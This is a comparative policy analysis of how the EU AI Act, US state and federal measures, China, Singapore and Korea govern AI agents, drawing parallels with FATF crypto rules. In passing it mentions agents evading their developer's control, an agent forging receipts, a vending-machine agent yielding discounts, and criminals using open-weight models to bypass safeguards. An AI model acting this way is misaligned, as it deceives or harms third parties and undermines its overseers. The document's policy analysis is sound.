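| Duty | European Union | United States | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the agent and its operator | In force: an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI | Voluntary, still at the stage of a concept paper | In force: labels on AI-generated content | Voluntary |
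| Keeping logs | Law not yet applied (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | No rule for agents | In force: general duty to keep network logs | Voluntary |
| Human oversight | Law not yet applied (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | Bill | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Ability to stop it | Law not yet applied (high-risk systems, from December 2027) | Bill | In force for illegal content and abusive users | Voluntary |
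| Reporting incidents | In force for the most capable models; high-risk systems from December 2027 | In force in California; New York and Illinois from January 2027 | In force for illegal content and cybersecurity incidents | Voluntary, mainly monitoring inside the firm |
| Testing before release | In force for the most capable models; high-risk systems from December 2027 | In force in California, where developers assess their own models; government testing is in a bill | In force for public services that can sway opinion | Voluntary |

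Only Singapore's column lists measures written with agents in mind, and none of them are binding. In Europe and the United States, most of the duties in force apply to companies that build very large models. The laws on monitoring and stopping a running agent have either not started to apply or not passed.

### How the AI Act covers agents

The European Union's AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent normally combines a general-purpose model with an interface, which makes it an "AI system" under the Act. So the rules for AI systems and the rules for general-purpose models both apply to it. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

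The Act's requirements for an agent depend mainly on what the agent is for. The Act bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, a class that covers uses such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. Other systems that talk to people or generate content must meet transparency requirements, and the rest face hardly any. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones, and that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems.

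Only high-risk agents, such as those that screen job applicants, will need logs, human oversight and a stop button. An agent that disputes phone bills probably never will, because consumer complaints are not on the high-risk list. Its operator only has to make sure that the people it writes to know they are dealing with an AI. This rule does not require the agent to say who runs it.

General assistants are harder to classify because the same agent can sort photos and rank job applicants. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which the provider describes in its instructions and advertising. A provider can therefore keep its agent out of the high-risk class by telling customers not to use it for hiring. A customer that ignores the instruction may take on the provider's duties, but a regulator could enforce them only after discovering the use.

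Gardhouse and colleagues see a more basic problem than classification. They think the Act's measures of performance (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit a system that gives one answer at a time, not an agent that makes many decisions. They describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine for a month. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them, and once offered to deliver products in person. No single output was a disaster, but the failure built up over many small decisions. This is a fair criticism of testing before release in any country. It is a weaker criticism of duties that apply while the agent runs, such as logs and oversight, but Europe has postponed those.

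Separate rules may apply to the model inside the agent. If the Commission considers that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others, partly on the basis of their autonomy and use of tools. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. They make the developer consider agents in general, but give it no information about what one small customer in Panama is doing.

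### Providers outside the EU

The EU AI Act applies to foreign companies much as activity-based licensing applies to foreign crypto exchanges, but it does not require a licence. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. The Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers (a deployer is a firm that uses an AI system under its own authority) if people in the EU use the system's output.

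If the Panamanian firm signs up customers in Lisbon, the Act applies to it even though it has never had an office in Europe. The firm is a provider because it built the agent and sells it under its own name. Its customers have no duties, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The owner of the Malaysian servers has none either, because the Act lists the businesses it regulates, such as manufacturers, importers and distributors, and the list does not include companies that only rent out computers.

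If the firm serves only Brazilians, the Act does not apply to the agent. The Act covers providers based on where they sell, so the French developer is covered only because it presumably also sells its model in Europe. A French company that sold a model only in Panama would not be covered. By contrast, a deployer based in Paris would be covered even if all its customers were Brazilian.

The FATF made nearly the opposite choice to the AI Act, requiring countries to supervise home firms but not foreign ones. A country that copied the AI Act would protect its own residents from harmful agents sold by anyone, but would do little to stop local firms from selling them abroad. Brazil therefore gains little from Europe's strict law. It needs its own law and Panama's help to enforce it, but Panama would have no duty to help.

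The EU will have the same enforcement gap as the crypto supervisors. The Act partly addresses it by requiring foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, unless their models are open-source and pose no systemic risk. Foreign providers of high-risk systems will also have to appoint one. The bill-dispute agent is neither a model nor high-risk, so its operator needs no representative. A Portuguese regulator would have to write to the operator in Panama, and New Zealand's letters to offshore exchanges are a discouraging precedent for that approach.

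An app store could arguably count as a "distributor", which the Act defines as someone in the supply chain who makes an AI system available in the EU. Regulators would then have a company within the EU that controls access to agents. But distributors' specific duties concern high-risk systems, so for most agents regulators would have to rely on the store's voluntary cooperation.

The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. It also exempts systems built only for scientific research, as well as testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A company whose agent misbehaves on its own servers before release may have duties as a developer of a powerful model, but not under the rules for AI systems.

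The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, will share enforcement with national authorities. According to the law firm Cooley, the AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and national authorities supervise most of the others. If a big AI company sells its own agent, one office can look at both the model and the agent. If a Panamanian firm builds an agent on a French model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that this split could delay intervention. It also leaves small foreign operators, who are the hardest to find, to the authorities likely to have the fewest specialists.

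### Sixteen more months for the high-risk rules

The rules on logs, oversight and stopping were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or education, now have until 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, have until 2 August 2028.

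*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed a compliance date in the European Union's AI law. According to its preamble, the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would supervise and assess them. In crypto, by contrast, dozens of countries passed a Travel Rule before they had anyone to enforce it, and the FATF still counted their laws. Postponing the date at least makes the delay visible, but it also shows that a rich bloc with a large civil service was not ready two years after its law entered into force.

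Some systems already on the market when the rules start will not have to comply. According to Cooley, a provider can go on selling the same type and model as long as its design does not change significantly. Software agents change often, so many of them should lose this exemption fairly soon. But the provider will judge first whether a change is significant, and it has an incentive to decide that it is not.

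The EU left other dates unchanged. Since 2 August 2026, new chatbots and agents that interact with people have had to disclose that they are AI. The European Commission (2026) named AI agents alongside chatbots when it published its guidelines on this rule. Providers of older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate. The amendment also banned AI systems for making sexual images of real people without their consent, starting on 2 December.

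### American state laws

Three US states have passed laws on the largest AI models, known as "frontier" models. California's has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois' will apply from 1 January 2027, according to KPMG. All three laws require developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state.

The laws also share a threshold, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts at more than 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the European presumption, with heavier duties for developers that earn over $500 million a year. In California a developer has 15 days to report an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company with the heavier duties. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent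 firm, but only from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins.

California's definition of catastrophic risk, which the other two states follow closely, covers agents that commit crimes such as theft or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and agents that evade their developer's control. But a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so the definition does not cover an agent that forges phone receipts.

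These laws place no duties on the operator of such an agent, even though the operator can see what the agent does. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* states that New York's law binds large developers and does not regulate deployers or users as a separate class. The developer must describe how it manages the risks of its model.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the case for starting this way. AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may be useless by the time it applies, but waiting for certainty leaves people unprotected. California therefore lets companies design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting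 point. This argument is convincing for the largest models, but operators hold much of the evidence about agents, and the laws do not collect it from them.

California's governor signed its law in September 2025, New York's governor followed in December, and Illinois' in July 2026. The three states adopted very similar definitions in a little over nine months, without prompting from an international body. All three have large economies and share a legal language, and a developer that already complies with one law has little reason to fight a close copy. These conditions would not help much with a country that wants to attract developers unhappy with other countries' rules.

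### Washington's accord and three proposals

The main federal arrangement is voluntary. Duball reported in September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). On 3 December, the administration's task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for the plan's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

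The four-week deadline is much shorter than any in the AI Act or Illinois' law, but it covers only the six companies that signed, and they can withdraw.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Rules on releasing a model | Who tests |
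|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Developers need approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest bill, and it would do the most about agents. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would fill part of a gap, since Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents. The phone company that paid out on a forged receipt could perhaps sue the developer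 instead of pursuing an operator in Panama. It is unclear whether a developer can prevent such actions when somebody else wrote the agent's instructions, and developers that publish their models' weights would find it hardest.

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, require "meaningful human oversight" in companies that build frontier models. That provision mainly concerns AI systems that do AI research, not agents that handle phone bills. The government would also test models before companies use them internally, which the European rules on AI systems do not cover.

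The proposal is a discussion draft with one Republican backer and is not close to becoming law. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. If Congress passed it early in 2027, those measures would start in the second half of 2028, well after the postponed date for Europe's rules on hiring software.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". FATF recommendations are similar in that countries may go beyond them. The sponsors' position is also a shift in Washington, where the federal government had been opposing state AI laws.

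The official work most directly about agents is at an earlier stage. CAISI started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and in the spring it invited firms in finance, health care and education to describe their problems with agents. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a concept paper from the government's cybersecurity centre on how to identify agents and record what they may do. Otsuka and colleagues say the concept paper names five areas of focus, but they found no guidance in it that a company could put into practice.

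### China's rules on services and exports

China regulates agents largely through rules for online services. Measures from August 2023 govern generative AI offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion needs a security assessment before launch. Providers that find illegal content must stop generating it and report it to the authorities, and they must limit or cut off users who break the law. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. A general cybersecurity law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months.

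On paper, China has more of the six duties in force than Europe or the United States. Most of them concern what a service publishes, so other laws must cover the damage an agent can do without publishing anything, such as by moving money or changing a database. China's clearest text on human control of a running system is a set of ethical norms from 2021, which state that people should be able to suspend an AI system at any time but do not bind companies.

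The 2023 measures also let China's internet regulator have foreign services blocked if they break the rules. India tried something similar with foreign crypto exchanges and recovered only a minority of the lost trade, but China has a much more developed blocking system, and many foreign AI companies do not offer their services there anyway.

As Otsuka and colleagues argue, an agent that meets the EU's transparency rules may still violate China's labelling rules, but a provider can satisfy both by attaching two labels. A conflict would be more serious if one country ordered a firm to hand over logs that another country forbade it to export.

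China also requires companies to get a licence to export some AI technologies. In August 2020 the government extended this requirement to several of them, including speech synthesis and software that recommends content by analysing users' data.

These controls may slow the movement of some know-how out of China, but they do not govern how a running agent behaves. A firm in Panama can download a Chinese model whose parameters are already public and build its bill-dispute agent on it. So China, like the EU, does little to protect residents of other countries from agents built on its companies' models.

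### Singapore, Japan and South Korea

In January 2026 Singapore published a governance framework specifically for agents, one of the first from any government. Its advice has four parts:

- assess the risks first, and limit which tools and data an agent can use;
- make named people accountable for it;
- put technical controls in place, test the agent before release and monitor it afterwards;
- tell users enough to use it responsibly.

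The framework recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person or department, and that firms be able to take a malfunctioning agent offline. It also warns that people who approve an agent's actions all day may stop checking them. A legal duty of "human oversight" does not solve this problem by itself.

Singapore's cybersecurity agency had already published an addendum on securing agents in October 2025. It covers agents that pretend to be someone else. None of this carries a penalty. Singapore is much stricter with crypto firms, so its leniency on agents seems to be a choice about timing more than a general dislike of rules.

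Japan's rules are lighter still. Its AI Promotion Act of May 2025 prioritizes innovation and, as Otsuka and colleagues note, contains no binding obligations. Guidelines for businesses cover safety and human control, but all six duties are voluntary there.

South Korea has a binding law, the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. Providers must tell users that they are dealing with AI. Firms whose systems have a high impact on people's lives or rights must arrange human oversight and keep records of their safety measures, and developers of the largest models must assess and manage the risks. The Act covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. However, the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large foreign company could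 easily pay that amount, so the representative may be more useful to the regulator than the fine.

### What the international bodies do

In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on AI. The Dialogue is a meeting for governments and others, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's 40 experts report each year on the risks and opportunities of AI but do not prescribe policy. The United States and Paraguay voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. Countries can ignore both bodies without consequence, and the panel does not assess how individual countries behave.

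The network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, but not China. A year later it changed its name to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Its members develop ways of testing models together, and in 2025 they ran a joint exercise that tested agents in several languages for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. This work is useful because regulators in different countries cannot compare results unless they test in the same way. The network tests AI systems but does not rate governments.

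The G7 reporting framework comes closest to a standard. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, with eleven actions such as testing before release and reporting incidents. Since February 2025 companies have been able to answer a questionnaire on how they follow the code. The OECD runs the scheme and publishes the answers. Participation is voluntary, and nobody grades the answers. The FATF's survey showed how much self-reports can differ from what assessors find, even when governments know that assessors will come.

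| Body | Sets a standard | Assesses countries | Attaches a consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No |
| UN scientific panel | No | No | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared testing methods only | No | No |
| G7 reporting framework | Yes, a voluntary code for developers | No | No |
| FATF, on crypto | Yes | Yes | Yes, through its lists |

The current political climate does not favour adding requirements to those in the table. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus that developers of frontier models should write and publish safety frameworks, but also a shift in international meetings from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption.

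### How far agents are along the FATF's path

The FATF's procedure has five steps: a shared standard, national laws that put it into effect, supervision of firms, assessment of countries, and a consequence for those that fail.

For agents, only parts of the first step exist. The G7 code covers developers, and Singapore's framework covers operators but comes from one country. Many governments have yet to accept any text that sets out what an operator must do. This is a serious omission because the operator can most easily see an agent go wrong.

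National law on AI agents is further along than the international standard. The EU, China, South Korea and three American states all have binding rules that affect agents. In crypto, by contrast, the FATF wrote its standard before most countries passed their laws. Starting with national laws means that a future standard for agents can be based on tested rules, but governments have already chosen different definitions. The EU regulates mostly by use, China by the type of service, and the American states by the size of the model, so any common text would require at least two of the three to change their approach.

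Supervision has barely begun. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models date from August 2026, and the EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because national supervisors were not ready. California has had its law for less than a year. Washington's auditors would be private firms hired by the AI companies. At a similar stage, crypto businesses had laws to follow, but hardly anyone checked whether they complied.

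No body assesses countries on agents, and none could do so properly without the standard. Countries face no consequences either. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for most breaches of the AI Act and up to 7% for banned practices. These fines would worry the French developer far more than a firm in Panama with no European assets. But the Act contains no measure against Panama itself, and there is no AI grey list that would lead banks to ask Panamanian firms more questions.

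## Which parts of an AI agent can move to another country

A firm in Panama with no European assets has little to fear from the AI Act, but most operators start elsewhere. Whether one could move there to escape a rule depends on what would have to move with it. An agent needs a trained model, a copy of the model's weights (its parameters), computers to run it on, someone in charge, accounts with other companies, a way to pay, and users. The table gives rough estimates for each part.

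| Part | Cost of moving it | Time | Who would notice | Main rule that applies now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars for a very large model | Months | Data centre, chip supplier, power company | AI Act if the developer sells the model in the EU; California's law on the largest models |
| Weights | Almost nothing | Hours | Nobody, if the weights are public | Almost none for public weights |
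| Computers | The building stays; renting elsewhere costs about the same | Hours to days | The old and new compute providers | Export controls on advanced chips |
| Operator | A few thousand dollars for a new company, much more to move staff | Days to months | Company registry, bank, staff | AI Act's disclosure duty if the agent deals with people in the EU |
| Tools and accounts | Little money, but another firm has to agree | Days to weeks | Every firm that provides an account | Telephone, banking and data protection law |
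| Payments | High for a bank account, almost nothing for stablecoins | Weeks, or minutes | The bank, or at most the coin's issuer | Anti-money-laundering rules |
| Users | They stay, but can switch to a foreign service | Minutes | App stores and banks | Consumer law, and most of the AI Act |

Training a very large model is the hardest part to move. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a long run. A model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $140 million. Newer chips are faster, and a model at the European threshold needs only a tenth as much computing. Even so, few data centres have enough chips free, and their owners know who the customer is. Moving a training run also brings little legal benefit, since the EU's AI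 Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever they were trained.

A model's finished weights are a file. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up one terabyte, which an office connection of one gigabit per second can copy in a little over two hours. Developers that keep their weights secret have strong commercial reasons to guard them. In January 2025 the American government introduced an export licence requirement for the most capable unpublished weights, but in May, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would drop the rule.

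A data centre takes a year or more to build and cannot be moved, but its customers can switch to another one in an afternoon. The trillion-parameter model fits on one server with eight high-end chips, so the operator of the bill-dispute agent could rent such a server in Malaysia today and in another country tomorrow. The compute provider sees the customer's name, the payment and how heavily the chips are used, but usually not what the software is doing.

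The accounts an AI agent uses are the hardest part to move to another country. To dispute a bill for a Brazilian customer, the agent needs access to the customer's email and bank account, and perhaps a phone number that the phone company will accept. It still needs these if its operator registers in another country, and the bank or email provider can still cut off its access.

The parts of an AI agent that move easily, such as a company registration, a rented server or a copy of the weights, are the ones a home country's rules would apply to. The customers and their accounts stay in the country where the victims are. This is a reason to prefer rules based on where the customers are, like those in the AI Act, even though they are hard to enforce abroad.

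### Who can switch the agent off

If the Panamanian firm uses the French company's model over the internet, every step the agent takes requires a request to the French company's servers. The French company can stop the agent at its next step by closing the firm's account, whichever country the operator is in. If it can see the requests, it could also notice that an agent keeps asking for forged receipts.

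If the firm is cut off, it can switch to another developer's model, probably within days, because much of an agent consists of instructions and tool connections that work with any capable model. The French company may also not check the firm closely, since the firm is a paying customer. Cutting off an operator works best if other developers learn why and also refuse to serve it.

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines needs no one's permission to keep using it. The developer can keep its next model private or sue over the licence terms, but it cannot take back the copy. But many firms that use open-weight models pay a hosting company to run them, and that company can close the account just as the developer of a private model can. Several hosts often offer the same open model, so a firm that loses one can switch to another.

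In its July update on crypto, FATF warned that criminals could use open-weight models and their own chips to get around the safeguards of commercial AI platforms. It said they might automate manipulating victims, writing code that exploits software flaws, and planning how to move stolen money. In the same passage, FATF describes cases in which attackers used fake profiles and deepfake video interviews to steal more than $1 million in crypto, but it does not link these cases to open-weight models. It advises authorities to strengthen supervision of crypto businesses and stablecoins, including their defences against deepfakes. It proposes nothing for the models or the chips, over which it has no authority.

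Agents may also make it cheaper to find a weak jurisdiction. FATF's *Horizon Scan*, a 2025 paper on AI and deepfakes, describes a scenario in which a sanctions-evasion specialist uses an agent to compare countries' laws and rank the routes with the least scrutiny. FATF adds that criminals could use software to read mutual evaluation reports, which are public, for the same purpose. A small criminal group that could not afford a lawyer to read 200 of these reports could soon get the comparison done for very little money.

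### Looking for a controller

An AI agent's operator can be hard to identify, and some agents may end up without one. Crypto regulators have met this problem in decentralised finance (DeFi), where services such as trading and lending run on smart contracts instead of through a company. People had about $86.6 billion in these services in May 2026, 85% more than three years earlier.

According to FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026), the standard never applies to the software itself. It applies to any person who has "control or sufficient influence" over the service. FATF sorts the services into three categories:

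- **Identifiable controllers:** someone runs the service and the authorities can find out who. The standard applies, even if the service advertises itself as decentralised.
- **Hidden controllers:** someone runs it, but the authorities cannot readily tell who. The standard applies on paper.
- **No controller:** nobody has control or sufficient influence, and the standard does not apply.

Most agents today belong in the first category, including the bill-dispute agent, whose operator is a registered company. An agent that somebody runs under a false name belongs in the second. The third should be rarer for agents than for DeFi. A smart contract can stay on a blockchain for years with no owner because its users pay for each transaction, but an agent needs a server, and somebody has to pay for it. The nearest equivalent would be an agent that earns stablecoins and uses them to pay for its own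 server.

If supervisors have tried all reasonable ways to find a hidden controller and failed, FATF lets them treat the service much as if it had no controller. This is realistic, but it means a controller can escape their duties by hiding well enough. A law that puts its duties on the "operator" of an agent would have the same weakness.

The approach to DeFi that FATF set out in 2021 has had poor results. In the 2026 survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had identified no DeFi arrangement on their territory that qualifies as a VASP. Four had imposed licensing or registration requirements, two had licensed or registered any arrangements, and FATF counted one that had taken enforcement action. Only 26 had assessed the risks.

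Some of the 132 jurisdictions are probably right that they have nothing to regulate. North America and Europe account for about 60% of DeFi activity, and the Middle East and Africa together for less than 10%. The 12 largest services hold over 60% of the money. But a few capable regulators could have covered most of such a concentrated market, and they have not done so. Bermuda has a single DeFi service, which applied for a licence on its own initiative and may have up to 1,000 active users.

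FATF gives regulators a list of signs that somebody is in control. Many of these signs have an obvious counterpart for AI agents, though FATF does not make the comparison.

| Sign of control over a DeFi service | Counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Can upgrade, pause or end the code | Can change the agent's instructions or stop it |
| Sets the fees and risk limits | Sets its budget and permissions |
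| Receives the fees and profits | Receives what it earns |
| Runs the website or app that people use | Runs the app through which people reach the agent |
| Holds the keys to the funds | Holds its passwords and pays for its server |

If being able to stop a service makes a person legally responsible for it, as in the first row, developers have a reason to build services that nobody can stop. FATF partly avoids this by saying that an emergency stop that its owners disclose and keep for safety may or may not be a sign of control. Agents need a stop button even more than DeFi does. Requiring everyone who runs an agent to have one would be safer than putting extra duties on those who have one.

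A company called bZeroX handed control of its trading software to a "decentralised autonomous organisation", a group whose members vote with tokens. The founders told their users that this would help them avoid the law, but they kept enough tokens to go on influencing the service. In June 2023 a US federal judge held that the organisation, Ooki DAO, counted as a person under the law and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. The ruling carries little weight as a precedent because nobody defended the organisation in court. An AI agent's operator could similarly try to give up control on paper by claiming that the agent now makes its own decisions.

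When a DeFi service has no controller, FATF turns to the regulated firms around it, such as exchanges that convert its coins, stablecoin issuers that can freeze them, companies that run its website, and banks that deal with it. For an AI agent, the equivalents would be the compute provider, the app store, the email company and the bank. Some of the firms around a DeFi service are legally required to check their customers, but among the agent's equivalents, only the bank clearly is.

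FATF's rule on where to license a controller would also work well for AI agents. Under this rule, a country should license companies created there and individuals who live or do business there. People move less easily than companies, so individuals would find the rule harder to avoid. A founder who lives in Lisbon and runs an agent in their own name could not escape Portuguese supervision by renting a server abroad, though they could still set up a company in Panama to run it.

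### When an agent pays in stablecoins

Cue, an app from the agent company Manus, already gives agents their own phone numbers and digital wallets, and the user sets the budget, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026). If agents pay in stablecoins, the Travel Rule may apply, depending on who holds the coins.

Suppose Amina, who sent bitcoin to Tomás in the earlier example, lets an agent shop for her with stablecoins. In the simplest arrangement, the coins stay in her account at an exchange and she gives the agent permission to spend them. Amina is the exchange's customer, and it has checked her identity. When the agent buys something from a seller with an account at a different exchange, Amina's exchange sends her name to the seller's exchange with the payment, so an investigator can find out whose money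 it was. But the details that the Travel Rule requires would not show that an agent chose the purchase, or which company runs the agent.

In a second arrangement, the operator keeps all its users' coins in one account under its own name. The exchange's customer is then the operator, and the exchange may know nothing about Amina, which is the nesting problem again. However, an operator that holds or transfers crypto for other people as a business fits the FATF's definition of a VASP, so it would have to identify Amina itself. A supervisor could also inspect the operator, which most AI laws do not provide for. None of this would help yet in Panama, which has not decided how to treat VASPs.

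In the third, the agent's software holds the keys to an unhosted wallet. A program cannot be anyone's customer in the legal sense, and no exchange is involved. The person who set it up may still be liable for what it does, but no firm has a duty to know who that person is. If the seller is also an agent with an unhosted wallet, the public record of the payment includes neither party's name. At most, the coin's issuer could freeze the coins, as with other unhosted wallets. According to GCFFC, participants at the Vilnius summit complained that no institution is responsible for finding out who controls a crypto wallet.

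Real products may fall in between. A wallet company that enforces Amina's budget can refuse a payment, which a regulator might see as control over the coins. Countries already disagree about whether running the app that connects people to a DeFi service makes a company a VASP. They will probably disagree about agent wallets too, which would let providers pick the country whose interpretation suits them best.

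An agent that buys data or computing time by the request may pay a few cents at a time. In countries that use the Travel Rule's lower threshold, exchanges would rarely have to verify the names on such payments.

Whether anyone needs to turn the coins back into ordinary money matters even more, because people usually go through an exchange or a bank to do it. FATF expects that users may need to do this less as payment systems develop, which would make regulated firms less effective as control points. AI agents could speed up this change, since an agent that earns stablecoins and spends them on servers and data might never need a bank, and neither might its suppliers.

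Banks and exchanges already have one duty that covers agents. The oldest part of Recommendation 15 requires them to assess the risks of new technologies, and FATF cites it in the *Horizon Scan* as a foundation for work on autonomous agents. A bank therefore has to assess the risks of accounts that agents operate, but no law specifies what it must ask the agent's operator.

### Manus moves to Singapore

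Manus is the clearest case of an agent company changing countries. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched the agent in March 2025 to browse the web, write reports and do other tasks for users. That summer the start-up, which had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

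*China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026) suggests two likely motives for Manus's move to Singapore, and neither has much to do with rules on how agents must behave. American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury was reportedly looking into a funding round that included the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark. A Singaporean company could also get advanced Nvidia chips more easily. Caixin Global (2026) reports that the company moved amid American pressure. Manus probably left China to escape American restrictions on Chinese firms, and the Chinese government objected.

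In December 2025 Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Chinese authorities started a review within weeks. A lawyer quoted by Caixin Global argued that Manus's technology for learning users' preferences was covered by China's technology export limits, and that the company's relocation and transfer of data abroad had triggered the case. In March 2026 the authorities reportedly barred the chief executive and the chief scientist from leaving China, although both had been living in Singapore and had moved much of their personal wealth there, according to The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta's US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026). On 27 April the government ordered the parties to cancel the deal.

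By then Manus staff had joined Meta's AI team and its earlier investors had been paid. Undoing the sale took months. In June The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that some of those investors were buying back the company, which was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In August Manus told some users that it would delete their data from after the sale "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions" (Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026)). In October its parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

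Gordon compares Manus with TikTok and the fashion company Shein, which also set up in Singapore under pressure from Washington or Beijing and got little relief from it. These cases suggest that a company's old home government can still reach it after it changes its legal home, if that government cares enough. China could act because the founders were in the country and much of the talent and technology came from there. But China was trying to keep technology. Few governments would bar founders from leaving because their agent had harmed foreign customers, for example by forging receipts in Brazil.

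The case is less reassuring for a foreign regulator. Within about 15 months, the company behind the agent moved from Beijing to Singapore, passed to Meta, and became independent again, while the agent stayed online for most users. A supervisor that wrote to the operator in June 2025 and again a year later would have needed a different address the second time, and perhaps help from a different country.

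The block may also change where founders start their companies. The newsletter article *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that it has discouraged Chinese founders who had hoped to use Singapore to raise foreign money. Gordon expects some to set up abroad from the start. If they do, China will have less control over them, and their companies will not be counted as having relocated.

### Products kept out of Europe and computing rented abroad

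A company can also stay where it is and keep its product out of a market. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold its AI features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main dispute with European regulators at the time was about data protection, over training on users' posts. Both announcements came before the AI Act entered into force, so they are poor evidence that AI rules lead companies to withhold products.

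Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models shows how little borders restrict the use of open weights. It barred companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions, but allowed Europeans to use products that others had built with them. A start-up in Panama could therefore build on a multimodal model and sell the result in Lisbon, although a start-up based in the EU could not lawfully build on that model.

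OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is a closer example because it is an agent. When it launched in July 2025, it was not yet available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. OpenAI said it was still working on access there and did not blame a particular law. Such delays are common and often short, and a company may need the time to comply, which is the purpose of the rules.

The best evidence that computing moves because of rules comes from chip controls. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, were training models in South-East Asian data centres with Nvidia chips they could not buy at home. American export rules at the time generally allowed foreign data centres to rent out such chips. So even training can move if the reason is strong enough. But the companies themselves stayed in China, and they moved the computing to get better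 chips, not to avoid safety rules.

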